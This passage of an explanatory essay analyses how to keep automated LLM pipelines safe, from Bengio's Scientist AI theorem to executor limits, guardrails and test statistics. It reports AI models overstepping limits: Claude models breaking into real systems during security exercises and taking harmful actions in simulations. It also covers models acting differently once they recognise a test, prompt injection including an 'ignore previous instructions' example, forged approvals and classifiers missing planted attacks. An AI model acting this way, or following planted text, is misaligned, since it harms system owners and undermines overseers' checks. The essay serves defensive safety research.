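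The argument therefore depends on both terms being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

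The paper presents the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure is small mainly because it treats them as independent. A predictor that misunderstood one kind of manipulative message could get all 10,000 wrong through that single flaw. If 1% of predictors had the flaw, the fraction would be 1%. The paper acknowledges that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argues that it would be rare because it would conflict with other evidence in the data.

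C_bad is plausibly small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors and so could favour them only by coincidence. But this argument doesn't show how small it is, and according to the paper, neither term can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling networks at random would help little, because almost none would be as accurate as a trained one.

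The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer the result, and that the check would keep the system safe if the predictor's probabilities were ideal. The last assumption is strong for a long chain of answers, because the check approves each answer separately and many acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would have to establish or assume safety over the whole run.

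LawZero hasn't yet shown such a predictor working. The paper lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no finished method.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, limits the argument to the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also excludes planted instructions, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor.

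The exclusions cover most of what could go wrong in the server example. The scaffold, which chooses and runs the commands, is outside the theorem. A stranger could plant a sentence in the log files that the scaffold copies into its question. The company's own staff could write a harmful goal into the program, and the storage provider might use a second predictor whose answers affect the first. The design offers some defence against planted text, because it records "ignore previous instructions" as text that somebody wrote. The paper leaves a full treatment of such attacks to future work.

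*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* critiques earlier work by Bengio and collaborators, mainly a theorem on predicting harm. That theorem fails completely if the theories the system considers don't include the true description of the world. The 2026 paper needs a similar condition for its accuracy, and defends it by allowing any theory that people can express in language, mathematics or code. The critique finds a similar weakness in the argument for a predictor without goals, which holds only as long as nobody builds an agent around the predictor. No theorem about training can ensure that nobody will, so preventing it is a matter of governance.

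Bengio proposes building a scaffold deliberately. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin objected that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent, because a user need only ask which action would most likely achieve a goal. Bengio replied that his team plans to do this, but by asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The danger is that a clever planner will find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. As part of his solution, the predictor would estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This is a research plan, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover the resulting system.

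Other critics doubt that training can produce a good predictor without producing an agent. In a discussion under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that the post starts from an agent trapped in a box, whereas developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations. The reply is that the model that fits best may itself pursue goals, because models that do so are more general. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would do harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. So this dispute depends on the size of R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured.

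*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system barred from acting can't learn what causes what. Data may show that two things occur together, but not which causes the other without experiments or prior assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author thought this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

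The predictor's dataset can include the results of experiments that people have already run, so the objection is weaker for established science than for new questions, such as how an unfamiliar server will respond to a command. LawZero would let the scaffold run searches and tools and give the results to the predictor as evidence. But as Bengio and colleagues say, training the predictor on how well its own interventions worked would bring back the selection for effects that the design exists to avoid. The critic expects laboratories that accept this risk to stay ahead.

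## Protections that can survive automation

If LawZero's training method works, it would preserve one of the five protections. Companies that run today's models also need measures that work regardless of what the training rewarded. Several such measures exist, and most act on the answer after the model gives it, so nobody has to read every answer.

### Narrow answers

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes/no answer carries one bit, and a choice from 1,024 commands carries ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a single yes/no answer could get an oracle released. But a pipeline asks many questions, and n answers can carry up to

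n × log₂ k bits

A million yes/no answers can therefore carry a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is enough for a sizeable program.

One argument holds that even a yes/no oracle could steer events. The oracle would answer honestly until people trusted it. It could then spell out a harmful plan one answer at a time, because any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros. A person probably wouldn't keep asking "Is the next bit a 1?", but a user who wanted a forbidden program could write a loop that did. Ordinary chatbots already work in much the same way. Each token from a 100,000-token vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, and software joins the tokens into an essay or a piece of code.

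The danger depends on what the receiving program does with the answers. Suppose a model sorts a million emails into "spam" and "not spam", and each answer only moves one email to a folder. The designer has two outcomes to check for each email, and at worst, wrong answers could hide them all. If the program instead joined 20 yes/no answers into one command, there would be 2^20 possible commands, or about a million, which is too many for a person to check.

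The number of bits in an answer doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A one-bit answer to "Should I erase the disk?" can ruin a company, while a million-bit birthday picture is usually harmless. Designers should check what each possible answer would make the program do, including at the worst possible moment. For example, restarting a database may be harmless on most nights but harmful during a backup.

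Armstrong and O'Rourke add a test for questions whose answers affect the outcome. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle outputs an answer. "Which disk is fuller?" passes this test, but "Will this bank fail?" may not. Without the oracle's output, the better answer is "no". But if a "yes" makes the depositors' programs start a run, "yes" can become the answer more likely to be right, and a one-bit output can cause the bank to fail.

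The main drawback of narrow answers is that they limit a program to actions somebody thought of in advance. Some narrow questions are also expensive to score. If an oracle picks the most promising research project from a list, its users can't tell how good the choice was without a comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results.

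### Limits on the executor

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The executor in the server example could run under an account that can delete files in one log folder and do nothing else. A developer can also write a list of allowed actions and have the scaffold refuse all others. The system still has direct effects, but the company has chosen which ones are possible.

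A spending limit works even if nobody knows why a payment is wrong. Suppose a refund program can pay up to $1,000 at a time and makes a payment every three seconds. Without a limit on the total, a fault could cost $1.2 million in an hour. A daily limit of $5,000 keeps each day's loss to that amount until somebody notices. On a busy day, the limit will also stop the program from paying genuine refunds.

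Delaying a program's actions partly restores the advantage Armstrong saw in tools over agents, that people can stop a plan partway. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. A delay helps only if somebody checks during those hours and the agent lacks permission to cancel the delay. It suits deletions better than urgent repairs, because a disk that is 97% full needs attention in less than two days.

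*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limits at the executor still work when an earlier check has failed. In the pipeline, a Researcher model gathered documents, a Validator model approved or rejected the task, and an Executor acted on a database of 1,000 email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe. In the protected version, the Executor acted only if the action passed two further checks. The action needed a signed, single-use approval for that task, and it had to be allowed by a written policy that did not rely on the Validator.

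In the more serious attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and signed them with the pipeline's secret key. In the other, they planted a document claiming that someone had already approved the task.

| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | Signature and policy | 0% | 0% |
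| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59% |
| Forged approval in a document | Signature and policy | 0% | 49% |
| Forged approval in a document | Signature, policy and filter | 0% | 7% |

The policy contained the damage even though the Validator remained fully compromised. When the researchers tested the two checks separately, the signature alone was no better than having no check, because the attacker had the key. A signature shows who approved an action, but not whether the company allows it. Signatures may still stop attackers who lack the key, but the study did not test this.

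The forged document never led to an unsafe action, but it made the Validator reject about half of the safe tasks. The difference between 59% and 49% is probably chance, since the added checks can only block tasks. A filter that removed claims of prior approval reduced the share of safe tasks rejected to 7%. With the filter, the Validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked those. The forgeries were blatant, so the filter might do worse against subtle ones.

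In the main runs, the 0% figure shows only that the Executor obeyed the policy, because the researchers took the policy from the same labels that they used to score the results. It doesn't show that the policy could recognise unsafe actions. A list of allowed actions that they wrote without using the labels gave the same result, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks. The study covered only one model and 13 types of action, and the comparison of the two checks comes from a single run.

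More runs would reveal little about the policy, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time, even when it wrongly permits an action. Writing rules for 13 types of action is manageable, but nobody can write them for every command an operating system accepts. A policy also doesn't stop harmful uses of a permitted action. A program allowed to delete old log files can delete the ones an auditor needs.

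### Separating instructions from data

Safin and colleagues' policy also shows a simple way to limit the damage from planted instructions. It receives only the proposed action and the resources that the action would affect, so text planted in a document cannot change its decision. The models earlier in the pipeline do read the document, so planted text can still influence which permitted action they propose.

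The Scientist AI design would build the separation into the predictor itself, using a method Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A program first converts each piece of text into a record that includes its source and time. If a stranger has written "delete the backups" into a log, the record would be something like "At 02:14, the web server's log contained the words 'delete the backups'".

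The scaffold then asks its own question in the form used only for facts in the training data, for example by asking for the probability that "deleting the backups will cause a loss of data" is true. The predictor receives the planted sentence as evidence about what somebody wrote rather than as a command, and it outputs a probability whatever that sentence says.

This protection should work better against commands than against lies. An attacker could lie instead, for example by writing that the backups are duplicates. The predictor would then have to estimate how reliable the source is, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to weigh the false claim against other explanations of the evidence. They don't rule out attacks that target the conversion program or distort much of the training data.

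Every step of a pipeline also has to preserve the labels. In the shop that issues refunds, a summary of a customer's email would have to keep the label "a customer wrote this". Labels alone would not be enough for existing models, because the design relies on a predictor trained on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, although they think retraining one could provide useful evidence.

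### Clearing memory

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) quotes a suggestion by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom to reset an oracle after each question, which would prevent it from manipulating its users over a long series of answers. The predictor that Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero* would have no memory, so each output would depend only on the current question.

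Clearing the model's memory achieves little if the scaffold copies the old record into the next question. Even without a record, an earlier answer may have changed files that the model later reads. Clearing memory works best when a program fixes all its questions in advance, as when it sorts 10,000 documents, because no answer can then influence a later question. Automation makes this easier, since people usually choose their next question after reading the last answer. A repair loop can't fix its questions in advance, because each one depends on which commands have already failed.

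A reset also leaves the weights unchanged. If training has given the model a slight bias, that bias can affect every answer, and the effects can add up even if the model remembers nothing from one answer to the next.

The checks around the model, however, often need a memory. A program that has no record of the first $1,000 transfer can't detect that the second one breaks the limit. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by letting the scaffold include a history of earlier queries in its questions about harm. A pipeline can therefore clear the answering model's memory and still keep a full record for the checks.

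### Human review of irreversible actions

A company can automate most actions and still have people approve the few that it can't undo. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a company with 10,000 answers a day would have 80 to review. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 40 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. Even at five minutes each, one engineer could review the 80 in less than seven hours.

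Even with fewer prompts, one person answering eighty in a row could develop the fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed, so the company should divide them among several people. Each prompt should also show what the action would do and why the model proposed it, since users of Claude Code seem to examine plans more closely than single requests.

The difficult part is deciding which actions a person needs to review. The model that proposes an action shouldn't decide this, because if it misjudges the action's effects, it could also wrongly conclude that no review is needed. A fixed rule can send every payment, deletion, publication and outgoing message to a person, but many of these will be harmless, and a narrower rule may miss dangerous actions. PocketOS had backups, so deleting its database could have looked reversible to anyone who didn't know that the same call would delete the backups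 too. Two actions that are each reversible on their own can also have an irreversible result together, as when a program deletes both copies of a file.

### Proof checkers

For some answers, a program is a much better reviewer than a person. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and tests every step against fixed rules. It catches close to 100% of invalid steps, however long or persuasive the proof is, and that rate doesn't fall after the first 50 proofs. If the only question is whether a proof is valid, automation can be safer than a human reader.

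Who or what wrote the proof also matters much less. Fornasiere and colleagues point to a long tradition in computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover must convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. The verifier can use the prover's work without trusting the prover.

The 2026 safety theorem for Scientist AI is a useful example because its proof is so short. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is the average of the chances within the loss bands, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band:

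P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band)

≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P(band) = C_bad × R_shell

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If somebody translated this argument into Lean, the checker could confirm every step. But it would not check whether C_bad and R_shell are small for a real predictor, or whether the designers' definition of a harmful event covers the harms people care about, so the machine-checked proof would not show that any actual predictor is safe.

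A formal statement can also differ from what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants to prove that withdrawals never overdraw an account, and a model supplies this:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is useless to the bank. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero upwards, and its subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is therefore true however much the customer withdraws. A person still has to read the theorem but not the proof, which may mean reading a few lines instead of thousands.

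The pipeline itself needs protection. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof with a placeholder and add assumptions as axioms, so the pipeline has to reject placeholders and unapproved axioms. A Lean file can also run code while Lean processes it, which is a reason to use a sandbox. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in a specialised oracle to manipulate its user.

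The greatest limitation of proofs is that most questions can't be stated formally. A proof can establish that a program never writes outside a certain folder, but not that the files inside are unimportant. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said it is essentially impossible to define harm with a formula in matters involving people and society. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability of harms that its designers describe in ordinary language.

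### A predictor as a check on actions

LawZero wants to use its predictor as a guardrail, a program that blocks risky actions. Fornasiere and colleagues give examples of questions the predictor might answer, such as whether running a piece of code would pose a security risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same use for agents that other companies have built. The predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is higher than people are willing to accept.

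Bengio and colleagues define the rule precisely for the release of an answer, and the same calculation can apply to an action. Let H be a harmful event, such as the loss of customer data. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

added harm = logit P(H | act) − logit P(H | don't act)

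It blocks the action if the added harm is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

Because the rule measures risk in log-odds, it is strict about rare disasters. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second, although the second adds a hundred times as much probability of harm. This strictness may suit a catastrophe that is normally very unlikely, but it's a poor rule for a server that is already at high risk.

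The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. In the server example, blocking every command lets the disk fill up, and the database stops taking orders. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and that a system that acts needs a safe default action.

Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 actions adds 0.05 to the log-odds, each stays under a threshold of 0.5. Together they could add 5, which would raise a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is a risk budget for the whole run, with each action using part of it. They leave the details to future work.

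A guardrail has to be right about actions nobody anticipated, which is harder than enforcing a list. LawZero's design would probably reject a request if a description of harm has several plausible meanings or the predictor can't give a reliable estimate. That makes it safer but stops some useful work, and how much won't be known until there is a working system. The nearest evidence of how reliable such a guardrail would be comes from Claude Code's classifier, a different kind of check, which let through about one in nine planted dangerous commands.

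In the interview, Wiblin estimated that adding a guardrail model as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. Bengio thought a guardrail could need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but he warned that a more capable agent might find loopholes in a weaker guardrail.

### From guardrail to agent

Bengio claims that the same predictor can become a safe agent if the scaffold chooses actions using a safety goal as well as the user's goal. But searching for the best action also favors actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

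Suppose a scaffold considers 1,000 commands. Of these, 100 are dangerous shortcuts that clear the alert more reliably than any proper repair, and the guardrail recognises 99% of dangerous commands. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a guardrail misses only one dangerous command in 100, the scaffold would still run a dangerous command 63% of the time, because it picks the most effective command that passes.

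Bengio accepts that this can happen when developers train the planner and the guardrail separately, and he calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. He proposes making them one neural network and training both parts together, which would keep the planner from favouring actions where the guardrail is uncertain. He says the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a network with random weights couldn't reach by luck.

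No published theorem supports this yet, and LawZero describes such agents as the subject of its current research. The claim also depends on the guardrail being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, since avoiding uncertain actions won't help if it is confidently wrong about a type of command. Bengio says the guarantee doesn't formally require uncertainty estimates, but without them it depends on the same disputed argument as the safety of the predictor alone.

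In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter who broadly defends the approach still worries about scaffolds that connect an oracle to the world in a feedback loop. He thinks they could produce dangerous agency, much as training on long tasks can, and worries much less about asking the oracle for a single plan. Another commenter expects most of the proposed safeguards to fail once systems become more capable than people. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* adds that a plan for curing cancer might include building an agent to do the research. A guardrail would have to detect the danger in that step, even though the agent doesn't exist yet and the plan's purpose is good.

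Some critics also think the method would be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model at the frontier would cost billions. Bengio therefore plans to release a rough guardrail first. He concedes that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it, because the guardrail wouldn't meet all the conditions, but he expects it to reduce some of the risk while his team works on the full design.

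## How to measure the protection that remains

A company that has put permissions, spending limits and a guardrail around its model still needs to know how safe the result is. It can measure expected harm, the average damage that one model does in one pipeline on one kind of work. It can then compare that number with two baselines: the same model with people reading its answers, and a model that developers have trained and deployed as an agent.

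If H is the expected harm per day, the residual protection, meaning the part of the original risk reduction that remains, is

residual protection = (H_agent − H_pipeline) / (H_agent − H_read)

If 100% of the protection remains, the pipeline is as safe as it would be with human readers, and if none remains, it is no safer than the agent. The table shows invented numbers of harmful actions per day for the same pipeline.

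| | With readers | Pipeline | Agent | Residual protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers, reckless agent | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 82% |
| Inattentive readers, reckless agent | 0.86 | 1 | 5 | 97% |
| Careful readers, careful agent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −125% |

In the first row, the pipeline causes ten times as much harm as the version with readers but a fifth as much as the agent, so whether it seems dangerous or a clear improvement depends on the baseline. In the second row, the residual protection is higher, although the pipeline hasn't changed, because inattentive readers gave the company little protection in the first place.

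The third row is possible because developers can train an agent to handle its tools carefully, while an answer-only model may not have had that training. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. That version's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

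A company that is about to stop reading answers should compare the pipeline with its own readers, while a government choosing between answer-only systems and agents should compare the pipeline with an agent. Anyone who publishes a result should give all three amounts of harm, because the percentage alone doesn't show why it is high or low.

Which setup looks safer can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a program runs one command for each of 1,000 alerts, clears 200 of them and does harm twice. When it runs in a loop on the same alerts, it runs 4,000 commands, clears 900 alerts and does harm six times. The loop is safer per command and per cleared alert, but it does three times as much harm in total. Without the loop, though, 800 alerts stay unresolved, and the company has to count the damage from full disks too.

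### One model, four wirings

Researchers could use the server example to test directly what each change adds. They would connect the model in four ways, using the same model and the same recorded alerts throughout, and restore a disposable copy of the server before each trial.

| Wiring | What happens to the answer | What the difference from the previous row isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | An engineer reads it and does whatever seems best | |
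| Approved | An engineer can only accept or reject the command | The engineer's freedom to change the command or try something else |
| Executed once | The program runs the command and stops | The engineer's power to reject |
| Executed in a loop | The program continues until the alert stops | Feedback from earlier answers, and selection by results |

The first question is the same in all four wirings, so the researchers can generate each first answer once and reuse it. Any difference in harm then comes from the wiring and not from chance differences between answers. No engineer should see the same alert twice, because having already decided once would help them the second time.

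If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a test with 1,000 alerts will produce about one harmful answer, which is too few for any comparison. The researchers could replace some answers with commands they know to be harmful. With 200 of these, they could measure a catch rate near 14% to within about 5 percentage points. They would estimate the share of harmful answers separately and combine the two numbers with the review formula.

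These four wirings provide only the first baseline. The second requires a version of the same model trained as an agent. Real pipelines also often include a schema describing the available tools, so a further trial should change only the schema.

The closest published comparison is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six leading models with direct questions and in three scaffolds, scoring about 60,000 answers in total. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among copies of the model and combines their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. These averages conceal large differences between models. On questions that test for flattery, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

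Much of the third scaffold's effect may come from the form of the questions. The scaffold usually dropped the options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the copies answered an open question. In a separate test, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration. The study measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals in the models' answers, but not what happens when a program executes those answers.

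Yu and colleagues compared text with action, and their design also separates attempted harm from completed harm. One version of their bank let forbidden transfers go through, and the other blocked them. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when it didn't. Researchers who count only completed harm would therefore miss many attempts, which matter if somebody later loosens the restrictions.

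### A measure for each protection

Expected harm doesn't reveal which safeguard has failed. For that, a company needs a separate measure for each of the five protections.

| Protection | Measure | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effects | Share of answers a program executes before anyone reads them | Rough estimates from usage data |
| Human review | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Yes, for one coding tool |
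| Separate questions | Change in later answers when researchers replace earlier ones | Yes, in small laboratory tasks |
| Narrow answers | Worst damage one answer could do, and the time needed to reverse it | Only ratings of what agents actually did |
| No reward for effects | Which results of deployed answers developers used in training | No standard measure |

A company can count unread answers from its own logs and plant errors in its own review queue. Planting errors also works for testing automatic checks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed.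 Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the withheld attacks, nobody could tell whether the classifier had improved in general or only on the attacks Anthropic had seen.

To measure how a model's earlier answers influence later ones, researchers can ask it the same question twice, once with its real record and once with the earlier answers corrected. If the model proposes a harmful command in 3% of cases with the real record and 1% with the corrected one, its earlier answers account for 2 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues used this method on running totals, but it is harder to use on a server because the corrected record has to match the state of the machine.

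The damage one answer could do depends on the executor's permissions, so a company can estimate it without waiting for a bad answer. Its engineers can work out the worst command the executor would accept, run it on a copy of the system and time the recovery. This rehearsal could have shown PocketOS that one call would delete both its database and its backups. Anthropic rates the severity of harm in real sessions on a scale from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, but those ratings cover only the harm agents did, which may be far less than they could have done.

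Only the developer's records can show what training rewarded. Those records should distinguish models that never learned from deployed answers, models that received the results of those answers as ordinary observations, and models that the developer rewarded for user approval or task success. An outsider can run a weaker test on a predictor by telling it that the program's selection rule is reversed and checking whether its probabilities change. If they don't, the predictor may still have a preference that this test didn't trigger.

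### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a company tests its pipeline on 3,000 alerts and finds no harmful commands. If each command is harmful with probability p, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%. At 10,000 alerts a day, the test can't rule out 10 harmful commands every day.

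| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Harmful commands the test can't rule out, at 10,000 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But if one command in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 3,000 commands has a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones, and the company has a 63% chance of at least one harmful command on its first day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes the more general point that a test can miss failures even when its queries are typical, because a model may face far more queries in use than in testing.

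The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated trials often aren't. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried each of 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times against Claude Code in auto mode, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each attack always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. Neither bound applies to kinds of attack the testers didn't think of.

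Researchers can estimate how often some rare failures happen without running millions of trials. One approach divides the path to a failure into stages. If a failure requires passing three stages, and the model has a 1% chance of passing each one it reaches, the overall chance is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a few thousand trials per stage can estimate it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, run more of their trials from partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. They use the model's internal activations to choose those answers, so the method needs access to the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that still works when an estimate is zero, which is the result an ordinary test gives when it finds no failures.

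The bound for a chain of answers also depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose serious damage requires four steps, each with a 1% chance of success, and the agent makes 100 attempts at individual steps. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing all four is about one in a million. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.8%.

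*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a published test of whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could carry out a dangerous four-step task. The models failed all ten attempts at every step. From those results, we can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 attempts if progress remains. The loop on the server is closer to the second case, because a failed command doesn't undo the changes that earlier commands made.

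Both results depend on the assumption that the model is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, where researchers had prepared the starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that a test of this kind can't check that assumption. The assumption would fail if the agent improved between attempts or found a route that skipped a step.

### Tests that models recognise

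A test that finds no problems is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each company the newest model did better than the older ones.

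These scores measure how well models can tell tests from deployment when asked. Models may not consider the question otherwise, and Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly. Models can also register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple detector could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activations.

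Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

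Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. After Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described some part of the situation as fake. The test therefore can't show how often these models would do the same to a system they believed was real.

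In an automated pipeline, a program writes the first question from a template, so a tester can reproduce it exactly by replaying real alerts. This is harder with human conversations. Later questions depend on how the server responds to the model's commands, so the test needs a copy of the server that responds as the real one would. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report each test's results together with how easily models recognise it as a test.

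### New scaffolds and slow failures

A developer can test a model only in scaffolds that exist before release. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require research and tools, and found that the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Liu and Han found much smaller gaps on programming tasks, so a developer can't assume that a result from one kind of work applies to another.

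The company that builds the pipeline therefore has to test it too, and test it again after changing the scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a good test should place the whole agent in a realistic situation with a real opportunity to misbehave. To check the test itself, they propose training some models to have a known dangerous tendency, then seeing whether the test detects it in several scaffolds and situations. If the test misses these models, finding no such tendency in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The test may also miss a model that hides the tendency when it recognises that it is being tested, even if it catches the models trained for the check.

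Some failures take longer to appear than a test lasts. A deleted log file may matter only when an auditor asks for it months later, and a security flaw may cause no harm until somebody exploits it. Testers can compare the full state of the server before and after each run instead of checking only whether the alert stopped, and they can check again after a month. The runs in which Claude reached real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic says its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to include impossible tasks, several agents at once, and runs with thousands of turns.

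### Usage data and incident reports

Usage data show how often pipelines could do harm. Anthropic found that 80% of about a million sampled tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval. Cursor reports that in its automatic review mode, a classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

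Cursor's figures don't count unread answers either, since a user who isn't interrupted may still be watching the screen. Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls into one session, so its sample is of little use for studying chains of calls. Some calls that look dangerous may be tests, and pipelines that make more calls count for more.

Incident reports show which failures are possible, including ones no tester had imagined, but they rarely give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic did report how many records it searched after its incidents. A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed another set of records with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe as the four already known. Dividing 4 by 481 million would still give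 a misleading rate, because most of those records came from work unlike the exercises in which the incidents occurred.

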